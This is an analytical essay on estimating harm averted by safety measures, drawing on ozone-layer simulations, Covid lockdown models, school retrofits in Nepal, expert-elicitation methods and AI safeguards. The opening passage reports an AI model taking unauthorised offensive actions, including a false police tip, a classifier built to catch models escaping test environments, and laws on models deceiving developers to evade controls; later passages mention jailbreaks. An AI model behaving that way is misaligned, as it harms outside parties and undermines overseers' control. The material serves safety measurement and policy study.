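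Unlike a nuclear plant, an AI company can replay an event. Anthropic edited the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the model, Claude Mythos 5, was not in a simulation, and the model still took offensive actions. Running such a transcript 1,000 times with small changes would show how often the model takes offensive actions. If it never did, the true rate would probably be below 0.3%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. A replay does not test barriers outside the company, such as the police spam filter, and a model that recognises the replay as a test may behave differently.

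The company also needs failure rates for its own barriers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Replaying the earlier incidents with the classifier running would show how many it stops, although a handful of incidents is too few to establish a low failure rate. If the classifier and the model were trained in similar ways, they may also fail in the same cases.

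Estimating the harm averted also requires counting the opportunities for an incident. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for the cybersecurity incidents, but dividing four models by that number would be meaningless, because a run can't reach a real website without an internet connection. The denominator should be the number of runs with internet access. Suppose 1 in 10,000 such runs leads to an unintended action, and each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm. Suspending internet access for a million runs would then avert 100 unintended actions and 0.1 expected cases of serious harm.

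### What AI companies must report

Outsiders could make these estimates only if companies had to report near misses, but current laws mostly require reports of harm. The EU AI Act requires developers of models above its compute threshold to report serious incidents, which it defines by results such as death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. California's S.B. 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

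The Californian law does cover one type of near miss. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But they need not report deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to provoke it. The false police tip would probably not have counted under either the Californian or the European definition, because it caused no serious harm.

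California's rule for self-driving cars is a better model for collecting such data, because it requires companies to report every collision, however minor, along with their mileage. An equivalent rule for AI agents could require companies to report every unauthorised action on an outside system, the barriers that stopped it from going further, and the number of runs in which it could have happened. Companies would also have to report how thoroughly they searched. Such actions can take time to come to light (Philadelphia's police complained that the false tip took two months to detect and report), and a company that searched harder would find more of them even if its models had become safer.

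## Simulating the world without the response

Analysts can find out how much an extra generator reduced the risk at a nuclear plant by running the plant's risk model again without the generator. The same approach works for a response that covers the whole world and leaves no comparison group. Almost every country has signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against ozone-depleting chemicals, and a country that refused would still have shared the ozone layer with the rest. Researchers therefore have to simulate Y(0), the outcome without the treaty.

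A simulation of this kind has two parts. One is a model of the hazard, which converts what people do into harm. The other is an assumption about what people would have done without the response. If H is the model, B₁ is what people did and B₀ is what they would have done, then

harm averted = H(B₀) − H(B₁).

Analysts can test H by entering B₁ and comparing the result with the recorded harm, but they usually can't test B₀ because it never happened.

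The formula subtracts simulated harm rather than recorded harm so that some of the model's errors cancel. Suppose 100 people were injured, but the model simulates 120 injuries with the response and 240 without it. If the model always overstates harm by a fifth, there would have been 200 injuries without the response, so it averted 100. Subtracting the simulated 120 from 240 gives an estimate of 120 injuries averted, which is closer to the true figure than the 140 given by subtracting the recorded injuries.

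### The ozone layer without the warning

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. They last for decades in the air and slowly rise into the stratosphere, where they break down and release chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone and is left free to destroy more. With less ozone, more of the sun's ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground. Molina and Rowland published the first warning about this in 1974.

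Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world without that warning. They assumed that production of CFCs and similar chemicals grew by 3% a year from 1974. The simulated world loses 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. At noon in midsummer, fair-skinned people in the northern mid-latitudes would burn in about 5 minutes instead of 15.

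The 17% is the loss without the response. The loss averted by 2020 is somewhat smaller, because the real ozone layer was also thinner in 2020 than in 1980.

Newman and colleagues had good evidence for their model of the atmosphere. When they ran it with the real history of emissions, chlorine in the upper stratosphere peaked at 3.4 parts per billion and then fell by 0.8% a year. Satellite measurements showed about 3.6 parts per billion in 2006, falling at the same rate. Simulated ozone agreed well with measurements, although the model produced slightly too much and made the winter winds around Antarctica last too long. A simpler model with different chemistry and air circulation gave very similar ozone losses after 2000.

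All the measurements come from a world with far less chlorine than the simulated one. In the real atmosphere, the combined level of chlorine and bromine (weighted for bromine's greater power to destroy ozone) peaked at about 4.3 parts per billion. In the simulation it reaches 29.6 by 2050, nearly seven times as much. Between 2052 and 2058, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics falls almost to zero. The air there has become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole, and because ozone absorbs sunlight, losing it cools the air further. Both models produce this collapse through chemistry known from Antarctica, but nobody has observed it in the tropics.

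### Would production have kept growing?

The assumption about people is much harder to defend. Newman and colleagues assumed that CFC production would grow by 3% a year, which was cautious compared with the 12% to 17% annual growth before 1974. But growth that fast seldom lasts, and production after 1974 was nothing like a steady 3% rise.

AFEAS's *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production*, a table of industry figures, shows that combined production of the two main gases, CFC-11 and CFC-12, fell 26%, from 813,000 tonnes in 1974 to 599,000 in 1982. It then grew by about 6% a year, back to 807,000 tonnes in 1987, the year of the treaty. If production had grown by 3% a year from 1974, it would have reached 1.19 million tonnes in 1987.

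Most of the decline came from spray cans. According to Bohm's *Controlling Refrigerant Uses of Chlorofluorocarbons*, aerosols accounted for 66% of the use of these two gases in the industrialised countries of the OECD in 1974. The United States banned most CFC propellants from 1978, and a few other countries passed similar bans. But production had already fallen by 14% in 1975, three years before the American ban. Consumer boycotts of spray cans and that year's recession may each explain part of this early fall.

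These bans and boycotts were responses to the 1974 warning, so a simulation of the world without the warning should leave them out, but a simulation of the world without the treaty should include them. Between 1975 and 1987, manufacturers made about 31% less CFC-11 and CFC-12 than they would have made with 3% growth from 1974. Crediting the Montreal Protocol with all the ozone saved in Newman and colleagues' simulation means crediting it with those earlier cuts too.

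The fall in CFC use in spray cans could happen only once. *Background Factual Papers on Current Production Capacity, Use, Emissions, Trade*, which the UN's environment agency (UNEP) prepared for a 1986 workshop, reports that other uses were still growing by an average of 7% a year, a rate that doubles them in about ten years. Production of CFC-113, a solvent, more than doubled between 1980 and 1987 in the AFEAS table. Growth of 3% a year from 1987 was therefore plausible for a decade or two, even though production of the two main gases had not grown since 1974.

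A rough calculation shows how much the rate matters. It assumes that the gases last 80 years on average and take six years to reach the upper stratosphere. Newman and colleagues found that ozone falls roughly in proportion to the chlorine added, so their figure of 17% for 2020 can be used to estimate the loss for other amounts of chlorine.

| Growth in production after 1974 | Ozone lost by 2020 | Ozone lost by 2065 |
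|---|---|---|
| 3% a year (Newman and colleagues' simulation) | 17% | 67% |
| 1% a year (rough calculation) | 10% | 24% |
| None (rough calculation) | 8% | 13% |

For 3% growth, the rough calculation gives a 79% loss by 2065, while the simulation gives 67%, so the lower rows are only a guide. Still, cutting the growth rate from 3% to 1% lowers the loss by about two fifths in 2020 and by nearly two thirds in 2065. Longer simulations depend more on the assumption about what people would have done.

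Ozone loss continues even without growth in production because the gases accumulate. Earlier measurements cited in *Global and hemispheric means of CFC-11 and CFC-12* show that concentrations of the two gases rose steadily from 1977 to 1984, although production stayed below its 1974 level throughout.

Studies differ by nearly three decades on when stratospheric chlorine would have reached 9 parts per billion, mainly because they made different assumptions about production. In an earlier simulation that Newman and colleagues describe, production grew by about 7% a year and chlorine reached that level in about 2002. It did so in about 2019 in their own simulation, and a third group of researchers expected it in about 2030.

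### Shorter and longer simulations of the treaty

Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, avoided most of this uncertainty by ending their simulation in 2013. They started the 3% growth in 1987, so their estimate covers the treaty but not the earlier bans. They used the recorded weather of each year, which let them compare particular seasons with satellite data.

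The Arctic winter of 2010–11 was unusually cold. The thinnest ozone over the region measured about 230 Dobson units, the standard measure of the ozone overhead. The simulation with the treaty closely matched that minimum. Without the treaty, the simulated minimum was below 120 units, far under the 220-unit threshold for an ozone hole. The Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013. In 2011, sunburning radiation would have been 8% to 12% stronger in the most populated parts of Australia and New Zealand, and over 14% stronger in Britain.

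Because the simulation uses recorded weather, its ozone loss can't change the winds and temperatures. Chipperfield and colleagues expect this to make their estimate for Antarctica slightly too low. Their figures are still better supported than those from the other simulations described here, because they assume that production grew at half its recent rate for only about 25 years. The researchers doubt that uncontrolled growth would have lasted until the middle of this century, because the damage would have become obvious.

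Each further step from ozone to human harm needs its own evidence. Chipperfield and colleagues cite an estimate by van Dijk and colleagues that the treaty will have reduced skin cancer cases by about 14% by 2030, or very roughly 2 million cases. Such an estimate must also assume how much time people would have spent in the sun without the treaty. If they had covered up or stayed indoors as the radiation grew stronger, fewer of them would have developed cancer, so the treaty would have averted fewer cases. But it would also have spared people the need to avoid the sun.

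Young, Harper and colleagues, in *The Montreal Protocol avoided a reduction in the terrestrial carbon sink*, included damage to plants in their simulation. If CFCs had grown by 3% a year, the world would be 2.5°C warmer by the end of this century than with the treaty. About 1.7°C of this would come from the greenhouse effect of the CFCs themselves, and the rest from carbon dioxide that plants stunted by ultraviolet radiation would fail to absorb.

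The central estimate assumes that plants take up 3% less carbon for every 10% increase in harmful radiation, even at levels far above any in the experiments. On this assumption, plants and soils would hold 580 billion tonnes less carbon without the treaty than with it. When Young and colleagues weakened the effect to a tenth of that strength, the difference was still 325 billion tonnes, so the result is less sensitive to this assumption than one might expect. But they call their scenario an extreme example, and they think that damage to crops would probably have led governments to act well before 2100. A more realistic counterfactual would be a later treaty, and the harm averted would then be the harm done during the delay.

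### When fear changes the hazard

A model of an epidemic has to include an assumption about behaviour, because a virus spreads through contact and people avoid each other when they hear that others are dying. A small change in that assumption can affect the result more than everything else in the model. The chemistry of ozone loss doesn't depend on behaviour in this way, since the chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone whatever people believe about it.

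Flaxman and colleagues (2020) estimated that lockdowns and other government measures averted about 3 million deaths in 11 European countries by early May 2020. They worked backwards from recorded deaths to estimate R, the average number of people each infected person infects. Their model allowed R to change when a government introduced a measure. To simulate the epidemic without the measures, they kept R at its starting level, adjusting only for growing immunity.

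Critics objected that a model in which R can fall only when governments act will attribute any fall to governments, including one that happened because frightened people stayed at home. Goolsbee and Syverson's data on visits to American businesses suggest that such voluntary changes were large.

Suppose 1,000 people have the virus and R is 3. The fifth round of transmission then produces 243,000 new infections. If a lockdown cuts R to 0.8, that round produces about 330, so the lockdown seems to have averted nearly 243,000. But if fear alone would have cut R to 1.5, there would have been only about 7,600 without the lockdown, and it averted about 7,300, which is smaller than the first estimate by a factor of 33. Both versions fit the recorded infections and deaths equally well, because they differ only in what would have happened without the lockdown.

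The criticism doesn't show that lockdowns achieved little. Fear might have faded after a few weeks, and some people may have stayed at home because the government's measures convinced them of the danger. The figure of 3 million is more defensible as an estimate of the deaths averted by everything people did about the virus, whether ordered or voluntary. Even then, it relies on a comparison with a Europe where people keep meeting as usual while millions die.

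The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) concludes that the lockdown of 23 March 2020 should have begun a week earlier. According to the modelling it cites, a lockdown on or just after 16 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. The British Medical Association's *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* gives this as a 48% reduction, which implies that about 48,000 people died in the first wave.

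Simulating a real lockdown shifted by a week takes less guesswork than simulating no lockdown, but the estimate still depends on how fast the virus was spreading during that week. If deaths are proportional to the number of infections when the lockdown begins, a 48% reduction in deaths means that infections almost doubled in the week. The table keeps the total at 48,000 deaths and varies the speed of spread.

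| Time for infections to double, 16–23 March | Deaths averted by locking down a week earlier |
|---|---|
| 3.5 days | 36,000 |
| 7.4 days | 23,000 |
| 14 days | 14,000 |

On 16 March the government had advised people to limit their contacts, and many had already begun to do so. The slower the spread in the week before the order, the less an earlier order could have reduced it.

Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson raised this objection among several others, as reported in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026). They argue that the model combines the effect of the law with that of voluntary caution, and that it was a scenario exercise which no journal had reviewed. The strength of the first point depends on what the model moved a week earlier. Moving only the order, and leaving voluntary caution on its real dates, would isolate the effect of the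 order, while moving both would include changes that people made by themselves.

The Office for Statistics Regulation, Britain's statistics watchdog, criticised the inquiry's executive summary for saying that modelling had "established" the figure, when the full report was more cautious. The inquiry accepted that the word was too definitive and introduced stronger checks on statistics in its summaries, but it has not withdrawn the estimate. Johnston's article gives no range for the 23,000, and including one would have been more useful than softening the wording.

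The count also stops on 1 July, so it includes any deaths that an earlier lockdown would only have postponed until after that date. The inquiry says that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary, which is a different counterfactual with a different death toll.

### Crediting a measure for disasters that could have happened

So far the simulations have changed what people did and kept the rest of history fixed. But luck also affects how much harm occurs. Woo (2017), in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, advises insurers to treat each past event as one draw from many possible ones. For each event, the analyst lists other ways it could have turned out, with a loss C and a probability p for each. The expected loss is then

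p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ + p₃C₃ + …

In 1991 a wildfire in the hills east of San Francisco Bay killed 25 people and destroyed more than 3,800 homes. Firefighters contained it only when the wind changed. Woo estimates a chance of a few percent that the wind would have lasted another half-day, in which case the loss could have been far greater. An insurer who looks only at the actual loss will underestimate the risk.

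The same reasoning can justify a response that seems wasted. In 1976 officials ordered a mass evacuation on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe because of volcanic unrest, but no major eruption followed. Woo cites a later study that estimated the probability of an eruption and concluded that the danger had warranted the evacuation, despite the severe disruption to the island's economy.

Rabonza, Lin and Lallemant (2022), in *Learning From Success, Not Catastrophe*, used this approach to estimate the lives saved by strengthening schools in Nepal. An earthquake of magnitude 7.8 struck the country in April 2015. By then engineers had strengthened 160 schools in the Kathmandu Valley, and the researchers had data on 70 of them. For each school they calculated

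expected deaths = people inside × chance of collapse × share of occupants killed in a collapse.

The estimate uses a 20% chance that a person inside a school dies if it collapses. The chance of collapse comes from a fragility curve, which gives the probability that a type of building collapses at a given strength of shaking. In a simulation of the earthquake, the strongest shaking at these schools is about 15% of the acceleration of gravity. At that level, an ordinary masonry school has about a 4% chance of collapse, while the chance for a strengthened school is well below 1 in 100,000. With the average of 134 people inside, the expected number of deaths in an ordinary school is 134 × 0.04 × 0.2, or about one.

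For the 70 schools, the calculation gives 25 expected deaths without the strengthening and none with it. With a different map of the shaking, it gives 68 deaths without the strengthening. Rabonza and colleagues prefer the first map because it better accounts for the local ground and how the fault broke, but the result depends heavily on the estimate of the shaking.

The 2015 earthquake struck on a Saturday, when the schools were almost empty, so the strengthening probably saved almost no lives that day. It would have saved 25 if the earthquake had struck during lessons. Schools in Nepal are in session for about 15% of the hours in a year, so the strengthening would save an average of about 4 lives if an earthquake of this strength struck at a random time.

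The estimate of 25 deaths averted, at 27 deaths per collapse, implies that only about one of the 70 strengthened schools would have collapsed without the programme. The fact that none collapsed is therefore weak evidence that the programme worked. Most of the support for the estimate comes from the engineering behind the fragility curves.

Rabonza and colleagues simulated 100,000 years of earthquakes to evaluate a programme to strengthen all 5,029 schools in their database. They gave each earthquake a 15% chance of striking during school hours. They estimated an average of 13 deaths a year without the programme and 1 with it, so it would save about 12 lives a year. It would save nobody in most years and might save hundreds in a rare bad year, so a count of actual deaths over one decade would almost certainly not show this benefit.

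This approach is convincing for earthquakes because strengthening a school doesn't change how likely they are. The assumption about B₀ is also modest, since it only requires that the old buildings would have stayed unchanged. Neither condition holds when the danger comes from someone who can see the protection and look for a way around it.

### What a model of AI misuse would need

To simulate the harm that an AI safeguard averts, an analyst needs a chain that leads from what the model can do to what people do with it and then to the harm. A simple version for one type of crime is

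expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × average harm per success.

The analyst calculates the expected harm with and without the safeguard. Suppose 1,000 people a year would use an unprotected AI model to try to break into company networks, 10% would succeed and each success would cost the victim $50,000. The expected harm without the safeguard is $5 million a year. If the safeguard deters 200 of these people and halves the success rate of the rest, the expected harm falls to $2 million, so the safeguard averts $3 million a year.

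Now suppose that the 200 who seemed to give up, and half of the other 800, actually switch to another company's unprotected model. The 600 who switch succeed 10% of the time and the 400 who stay succeed 5% of the time, for a total of 80 successes and $4 million in harm. The safeguard then averts only $1 million. The company would estimate $4 million from its own records, because they would include only the 20 successes by the 400 who stayed.

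Researchers can test some of these links. Randomised trials, such as Yu and colleagues' trial of network attacks, measure the chance of success. Insurance claims and police records give the cost of ordinary intrusions. The numbers of people who would try and who would switch tools are much harder to observe because criminals do not report their plans. The harm per success is also a guess for an engineered pandemic.

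At least two attempts at such a chain were published in 2025. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues built models of nine different cyberattacks. They divided each attack into steps and modeled how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. Human experts, and language models standing in for experts, estimated these quantities from AI systems' scores on two hacking benchmarks. The researchers then combined the estimates using repeated random draws. The benchmark scores are measured, but converting them into what criminals would achieve depends on judgment. The random draws show how uncertainty in the estimates affects the total, but they don't test whether the estimates are right.

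*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes a hypothetical developer that asks testers to get around its safeguards and records how much effort this takes. The developer then enters the result into a model that estimates how much such an obstacle would discourage misuse. The developer can measure the testers' effort, but it has to use judgment to estimate how many would-be attackers would give up at that level of effort and how much harm they would otherwise have done.

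Errors in the links multiply. If three links could each be wrong by a factor of 3, the total could be wrong by a factor of 27 when all the errors point the same way, or about 7 when they are independent. Developers could reduce the uncertainty by testing the chain against the real world, as Newman and colleagues tested their simulated atmosphere. They would use the chain to predict how many intrusions investigators will trace to a protected AI model over the next year, then compare the prediction with the count. For common crimes, a few years of such comparisons would expose a badly wrong estimate of attempts or success. For a catastrophe that has never happened, developers would learn little from a count of zero, as with core damage at nuclear plants.

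## Asking experts what would have happened

Barrett, Murray and colleagues asked experts for some of the numbers in their cyberattack models because nobody had measured them. Experts have to supply the whole estimate when the response was a single decision, no similar place or company went without it, the record is too short to show a trend, and nobody has a tested model of what people would otherwise have done.

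Suppose a company develops a voice-cloning tool and, after warnings about phone fraud, delays its release for a year. An analyst could ask ten experts how much fraud the delay averted and average their answers. But two experts might both say $3 million for opposite reasons, and the analyst couldn't tell from their answers alone.

### From a question to an estimate

It helps to split the counterfactual into parts that experts can consider one at a time:

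fraud averted = frauds with the new tool × share impossible with other tools × average loss.

If criminals would have used the tool for 2,000 frauds, 30% of which would have been impossible with any other tool, and victims lose $5,000 on average, the delay averted $3 million in losses.

Each expert privately gives a range and a best guess for every part. If the analyst asks for 90% ranges, about one true value in ten should fall outside them. The analyst then circulates the answers and reasons without names, and everyone answers again. One expert might have put the share at only 10% because a free tool of similar quality appeared that spring. If the others did not know this and now agree, the estimate falls to $1 million. If the analyst had asked only for totals, the experts might never have found out that they disagreed about a single fact.

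Finally, the analyst combines the answers. A computer can draw a random value for each of the three parts, multiply them, and repeat this thousands of times. Multiplying the three upper limits would make the upper limit for the total too high, because all three parts are unlikely to be that high at once.

Experts should give their first answers privately because teams that start with a discussion can agree too early, as Alice Leung, a researcher at the defence contractor Raytheon BBN, explains in Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions*.

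### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, invented the Delphi method during the Cold War. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions.

| Method | Contact between experts | What each expert gives | Usual way of combining answers |
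|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous written reasons between rounds | Ratings or estimates | Median of the last round |
| IDEA | Open discussion between two private rounds | Lowest and highest plausible values, then a best guess | Average of the second round |
| Cooke's method | None needed | A middle estimate and a 90% range | Average weighted by performance on questions with known answers |

Delphi works well for a large, scattered panel, and its anonymity stops a senior member from dominating. The discussion in IDEA is better at clearing up misunderstandings, such as whether "fraud" includes failed attempts, but a confident speaker can sway the group. Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who know the limits of their knowledge, but it takes more preparation. The analyst needs ten or more test questions from the same field whose answers the experts don't know. The methods can be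 combined, for example by collecting answers with IDEA and weighting them with Cooke's method.

Suppose three experts each give 90% ranges for ten test questions. Cooke's method gives each expert two scores. The accuracy score is a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least this large between the ranges and the true values if the expert's stated probabilities were right. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the accuracy score is below a cut-off, here 0.05. The experts then estimate how many incidents there would have been without a safety rule.

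| Expert | True values inside the range | Accuracy | Information | Share of weight | Incidents without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 77% | 200 |
| B | 6 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 23% | 400 |
| C | 4 of 10 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0% | 900 |

(The accuracy scores assume that the true values fell about evenly on either side of the middle estimates.)

If 150 incidents occurred with the rule, weighting the experts equally gives an estimate of 500 − 150 = 350 incidents averted, while Cooke's weights give 246 − 150 = 96. Cooke's method gives no weight to Expert C, whose answers were the most precise but too often wrong.

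The weights can depend heavily on luck. If one more of B's ranges had contained the true value, B's accuracy score would have been 0.31 and B's share of the weight 48%. The estimate would then have been that the rule averted about 146 incidents.

### Testing experts on questions that have answers

In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that used the method. They calculated weights from 80% of each study's test questions and checked the combined answers against the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that multiplies accuracy by information. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since equal weights did better on accuracy alone.

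These tests cover only questions whose answers researchers can look up. An expert who predicts next year's incidents well may still be bad at estimating what would have happened without the rule.

A closer test is to ask experts to predict the result of a randomised trial. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for the laboratory trial in which novices worked with or without AI. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. An analyst therefore shouldn't assume that the person who knows most about viruses can best judge how much AI helps. But trials are usually short, and someone who predicts their results well may still misjudge the effect of a treaty over twenty years.

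### Worlds that can be rerun

IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, found a way to test judgments about what would have happened. When it set up a programme for this in 2017, hardly anyone had measured how accurate such judgments were. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, there was therefore little evidence that the lessons organisations draw from their failures are usually right.

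The FOCUS programme used simulated worlds, where researchers can rerun history with one thing changed and count how often each outcome occurs. Forecasters read a report on one run and then judged what the change would have done. One 57-page report described a game of Civilization V, in which computer-controlled empires compete. The Inca had become by far the most powerful empire by turn 500, and forecasters had to estimate whether that would still have happened if the river around the Inca capital had dried up at the start. Another simulation modelled an epidemic called PurplePox, and one question was how much closing schools would slow its spread.

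Four teams competed in the first round. Quartz reports that 30 superforecasters answered 100 questions over a year, across four simulations. Intelligence analysis students were the control group, and two research companies entered teams. Raytheon BBN recruited members of the public through advertisements in Dayton, Ohio, and led them through eight steps that alternated between private and group work.

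The rules limited forecasters to about what a real analyst would know. The superforecasters could run 50 ordinary games to learn how things usually turned out, but they could not use machine learning or test the changes themselves. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped lead their team, explained these limits in 2019 in 80,000 Hours' *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*.

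Tetlock's early impression was that some people who knew Civilization V well made poor forecasts, while others who knew little about it but followed simple statistical rules did reasonably well. Quartz attributes the superforecasters' success to combining general frequencies with the details of each case. For example, before reading the report, Ezra Karger, an economist on the team, worked out how often each outcome had occurred among the 300 civilisations in the 50 practice games. IARPA says the programme made analysts better at learning from the past, but its summary gives no scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

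Skill in a game may also not transfer to real history. In Conversations with Tyler's *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox (Ep. 93)* (2020), Tetlock suggests checking beliefs about the past indirectly, through the forecasts they usually imply. For instance, someone who believes that a filter prevented most misuse of an AI model should expect more misuse when a similar model is released without one. If such forecasts keep failing, the belief about the past becomes less plausible.

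Karger later helped apply the idea to language models. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models reports on simulated epidemics among 5,000 people. The models predicted new infections with and without a vaccination campaign on day 21, and the researchers scored the answers against 1,000 reruns. All 23 models that answered every vaccination question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. Without vaccination, however, only 7 of the 24 beat a textbook epidemic model that used the same report. An analyst with a reasonable model of the hazard should therefore run it before relying on judgment.

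The same study found that judging the direction of a change is much easier than judging its size. In a strategy game, the language models received a new fact about the future and could revise their forecasts. When the fact mattered, they revised in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often misjudged how much to revise, and none beat a baseline that ignored the fact. An expert panel with the same weakness could correctly judge that a response averted harm but badly misestimate how much.

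Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) note that the computer opponents in *ForecastBench-Sim*, an earlier version of the benchmark, follow fixed rules, so skill at predicting them may not carry over to people who adapt. This caution applies to AI misuse.

### Epidemics with and without AI safeguards

The most detailed numbers for AI safeguards come from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a Forecasting Research Institute project that surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The researchers asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how certain AI capabilities and safeguards would change that probability. The table gives the median expert's answers.

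| Assumed situation | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No particular assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

Under the combined safeguards, AI companies would protect their models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, and the law would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the AI measures also included keeping the leading models' weights private.

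Subtracting 0.4% from 1.25% suggests that the package would avert 0.85 percentage points of risk, or nearly 90% of the risk added by AI. If each epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, that is at least 850 expected deaths averted a year. An AI company can't credit all of this to its own safeguards, because the package also includes screening DNA orders.

The difference between two medians can also be far from the typical expert's view of the effect. Suppose three experts think the package would cut the risk from 0.2% to 0.1%, from 1.25% to 1.2%, and from 5% to 0.4%. The medians are 1.25% without the package and 0.4% with it, as in the study, which is a difference of 0.85 points. But the experts' estimated reductions are 0.1, 0.05 and 4.6 points, and their median is only 0.1 points. Analysts should calculate each expert's difference first and then combine the differences.

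A forecast that assumes a safeguard is in place may reflect more than the safeguard's effect. Experts asked to imagine that governments require DNA screening might also imagine that governments are more careful about laboratories in general, or that a frightening near miss has just occurred. Either assumption would confound the estimate. To avoid this, researchers should ask experts to assume that only the safeguard differs.

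The study concerns a future situation that may not arise, so it records what experts believe safeguards would do and contains no observed effects. Its panel also did badly on a question that researchers could check. Most participants thought that AI would not match the top virologists on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. This error about the speed of AI progress is a reason to treat the 0.4% with caution, although it does not prove that the participants also misjudged the safeguards.

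### RAND's panel on laws and policies

In January and February 2025, RAND used the Delphi method, which it invented, to compare ways of preventing an AI catastrophe. In three online rounds, 24 American experts in AI technology and policy judged 11 categories of measures that might lead developers to reduce the risk (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*).

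The experts were not very optimistic about any of the measures. They considered voluntary safety standards and rewards for finding and disclosing risks the most promising. They considered mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising. They thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

This ranking does not show which measures would avert the most harm, because the experts also considered how feasible each one was. Suppose mandatory audits would cut the risk by 50% but have a 5% chance of becoming law, while voluntary standards would cut it by 5% and have an 80% chance of adoption. The expected reductions are 2.5% for the audits and 4% for the standards, so the weaker measure ranks higher. A legislature deciding whether to adopt audits needs an estimate of how much they would reduce the risk if adopted,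 which is 50%, rather than the 2.5% that factors in their chance of becoming law.

The panel judged most of the categories less feasible at the end than at the start. The experts may have learned from each other's objections or just moved towards the group's opinion. A Delphi study can't show which happened without an outcome to check against. Feasibility can also change quickly, and the panel gave its answers almost a year before California's S.B. 53 took effect.

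### How far to trust the answers

Without a formal exercise, officials would often rely on someone's unstated guess. A structured estimate at least puts the assumptions in writing, so critics can challenge them and researchers can replace them with new findings. After the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters saw the result of the laboratory trial, most slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak. Their forecasts also converged, but they saw each other's answers as well as the result, so the convergence does not show that the evidence alone persuaded them.

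Agreement among experts is much weaker evidence when they rely on the same sources. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock imagines five advisers who each give a 70% chance that Osama bin Laden is in a certain compound. If each has different evidence, the combined estimate should be higher than 70%, and Tetlock's statisticians would have raised it to about 85%. If all five have read the same report, it should stay near 70%. People who study AI risk often read the same evaluations and attend the same workshops. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 46 experts is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. Recruiting experts from different fields reduces this problem more than adding experts from the same field.

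Experts also can't check their estimates of what would have happened. In Tetlock's earlier research on political forecasts, experts who were 85% confident were right only about 65% to 70% of the time, but they could discover their overconfidence by checking what happened. Someone who overestimates what a safeguard prevented never gets that correction, and hindsight bias can make the outcome seem to have been obvious.

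Many experts also have a stake in the answer. Tetlock points out that American conservatives credited President Reagan with ending the Cold War, while liberals thought the Soviet Union would have collapsed anyway, and neither side could rerun the 1980s to check. An AI company's staff have an incentive to believe that its safeguards work, and biosecurity researchers may benefit if people think the danger is large. In the 2025 study, generalist forecasters and experts gave similar estimates of how AI capabilities would raise the risk, which makes professional interest a less likely explanation for those numbers. Any panel should publish each member's funding, employer and estimates, so that readers can check whether the people with the most to gain gave the highest figures.

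## How knowing the outcome distorts expert judgment

Experts who judge a response years later know how things turned out, and this can distort their answers even if they have nothing to gain. Hindsight bias is believing, after an event, that it was more likely than it seemed beforehand. Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result instead of by what the people who made it could have known.

Suppose the company with the voice-cloning tool delays its release, and no wave of phone fraud follows. At the time, a panel member would have said releasing the tool had a 30% chance of causing such a wave. Because of hindsight bias, the same person now thinks the danger was always small, so the delay seems to have averted little. Outcome bias can appear even if the estimate stays at 30%. The panel member agrees that the danger was real but still calls the delay a waste because nothing happened.

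### Hindsight bias

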